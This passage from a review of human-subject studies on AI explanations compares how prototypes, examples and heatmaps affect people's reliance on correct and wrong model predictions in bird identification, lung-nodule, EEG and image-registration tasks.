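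The same effect could be milder with a continuous estimate. In bird identification, a single switch turns a right answer into a wrong one. In regression, an explanation that raised the weight of advice from 0.6 to 0.7 would move a person's final estimate towards the model's by a further tenth of the gap between the person's first estimate and the model's. This would do little harm when the model was off by two days, but the few very large errors would still be dangerous.

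In a second part, participants had to guess the AI's suggestion for four new photographs from the explanation. When the AI was wrong but both examples belonged to the species it suggested, people with examples guessed the suggestion more often than people with maps, by 34 percentage points. When the AI was right but only one of the two examples belonged to that species, which Casolin and colleagues called a low-quality explanation, people with examples guessed the suggestion less often than people with maps, by 29 points.

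Good examples thus made a wrong suggestion easier to recognise, but in the first part, where nearly all the examples were good, they made wrong suggestions more convincing. The results on quality come from only four photographs, one for each combination of right or wrong AI suggestion and high- or low-quality examples, so an unusual bird could account for part of either difference.

Casolin and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons had conflicting results. In a clinical study by Du and colleagues, people accepted recommendations equally often with either style. Humer and colleagues found that examples helped people spot wrong advice about images, while maps had no significant effect. The tasks, the AI's accuracy and the quality of the examples all varied, so there may be no general answer to which style is better.

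### Prototypes for medical readers

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024), six radiologists rated 36 lung nodules on CT images from 1 (benign) to 5 (malignant). The model, Proto-Caps, first scores features that radiologists use, such as how round a nodule is or how sharp its edge is. It can then show an example for each feature. This avoids one problem of the fetal-age display, because the reader knows which feature is supposed to be alike in the two pictures.

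The radiologists saw 12 cases with only the model's rating, 12 with the rating and feature scores, and 12 with the full explanation, which added prototypes. The team chose the cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, compared with 7 per cent in normal use. When the model was right, the radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation. When it was wrong, the full explanation made them less accurate, while feature scores alone made little difference. The more explanation they saw, the more confident they tended to be in the model's wrong ratings.

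This pattern matches the one for examples in bird identification, but the evidence is weak. Each type of display was tested on a different set of 12 nodules, only six of them wrongly rated, so a few difficult nodules could have produced the drop. The five-point scale lies between classification and regression, since a radiologist can move part of the way toward the model's rating, such as from 2 to 3 when the model gives a 4. Gallée and colleagues counted answers within one point of the reference rating as correct, which hides many of these small moves.

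*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger improvement. Eight medical workers, none of them specialists in EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), sorted 100 recordings into six categories. With a prototype model, their accuracy rose from 47 to 71 per cent, and each decision took 32 seconds instead of 25. Half of the invited group started with the AI and half without it, with two weeks between the sessions. This separates the effect of the AI from that of practice better than a fixed order does.

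The display showed a similar recording and a bar chart of the model's predicted probabilities, and no group saw the bar chart alone. The whole 24-point gain could therefore have come from the predictions, as most of the improvement did in the study by Nicolson and colleagues.

Later studies were narrower. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports one radiologist's ratings of ProtoPNet explanations for breast masses. She found the explanations satisfactory for 89 per cent of the masses classified as malignant but only 50 per cent of those classified as benign. Explanations scored lower if they highlighted areas she would not have looked at, so the ratings measured plausibility. *Tell me why* (2025) tested whether each prototype represents one thing, using up to 50 images in which that prototype had influenced the prediction. One prototype matched the "breast" part in every image, and another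 matched a human in 82 per cent of images. The paper notes that this does not show how the explanations would affect anyone's decisions.

### When the measures disagree

Questionnaires and accuracy tests can give opposite results about whether explanations help people. *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) describes a study in which people checked whether software had correctly aligned a flat medical image with a 3D scan. Participants were right 55 per cent of the time on their own, 71 per cent with the AI's verdict, and 68 per cent with the verdict and explanations, which were not prototypes. Yet they gave higher ratings for trust and helpfulness when they had the explanations.

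Users' preferences can also be a poor guide to which explanation style works best. According to Casolin and colleagues, participants in the text and table experiments in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) often found feature-based explanations easier to use but were more accurate with examples. No accuracy test backed up users' preference for overlays in the interactivity study by Panigrahi and colleagues.

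HIVE asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they chose it over one with explanations. The average was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as naming birds and 10.9 points for high-risk ones such as driving. They answered after a task in which explanations had often failed to reveal wrong predictions. Their ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 once they learned their scores, so people who never get feedback may keep overestimating how much an explanation has taught them.

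Automatic measures are no substitute for experiments with people. For Grad-CAM, Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in each prediction and how well the heatmap covered the object.

Error detection needs a different test in image regression, because nearly every predicted age is slightly wrong. An experimenter could show readers a scan and its predicted age, with or without the prototypes, and ask how many days off they think the prediction is. If their answers followed the actual errors more closely with the prototypes, readers would have a reason to adjust their own age estimates towards the model's by different amounts for different scans.
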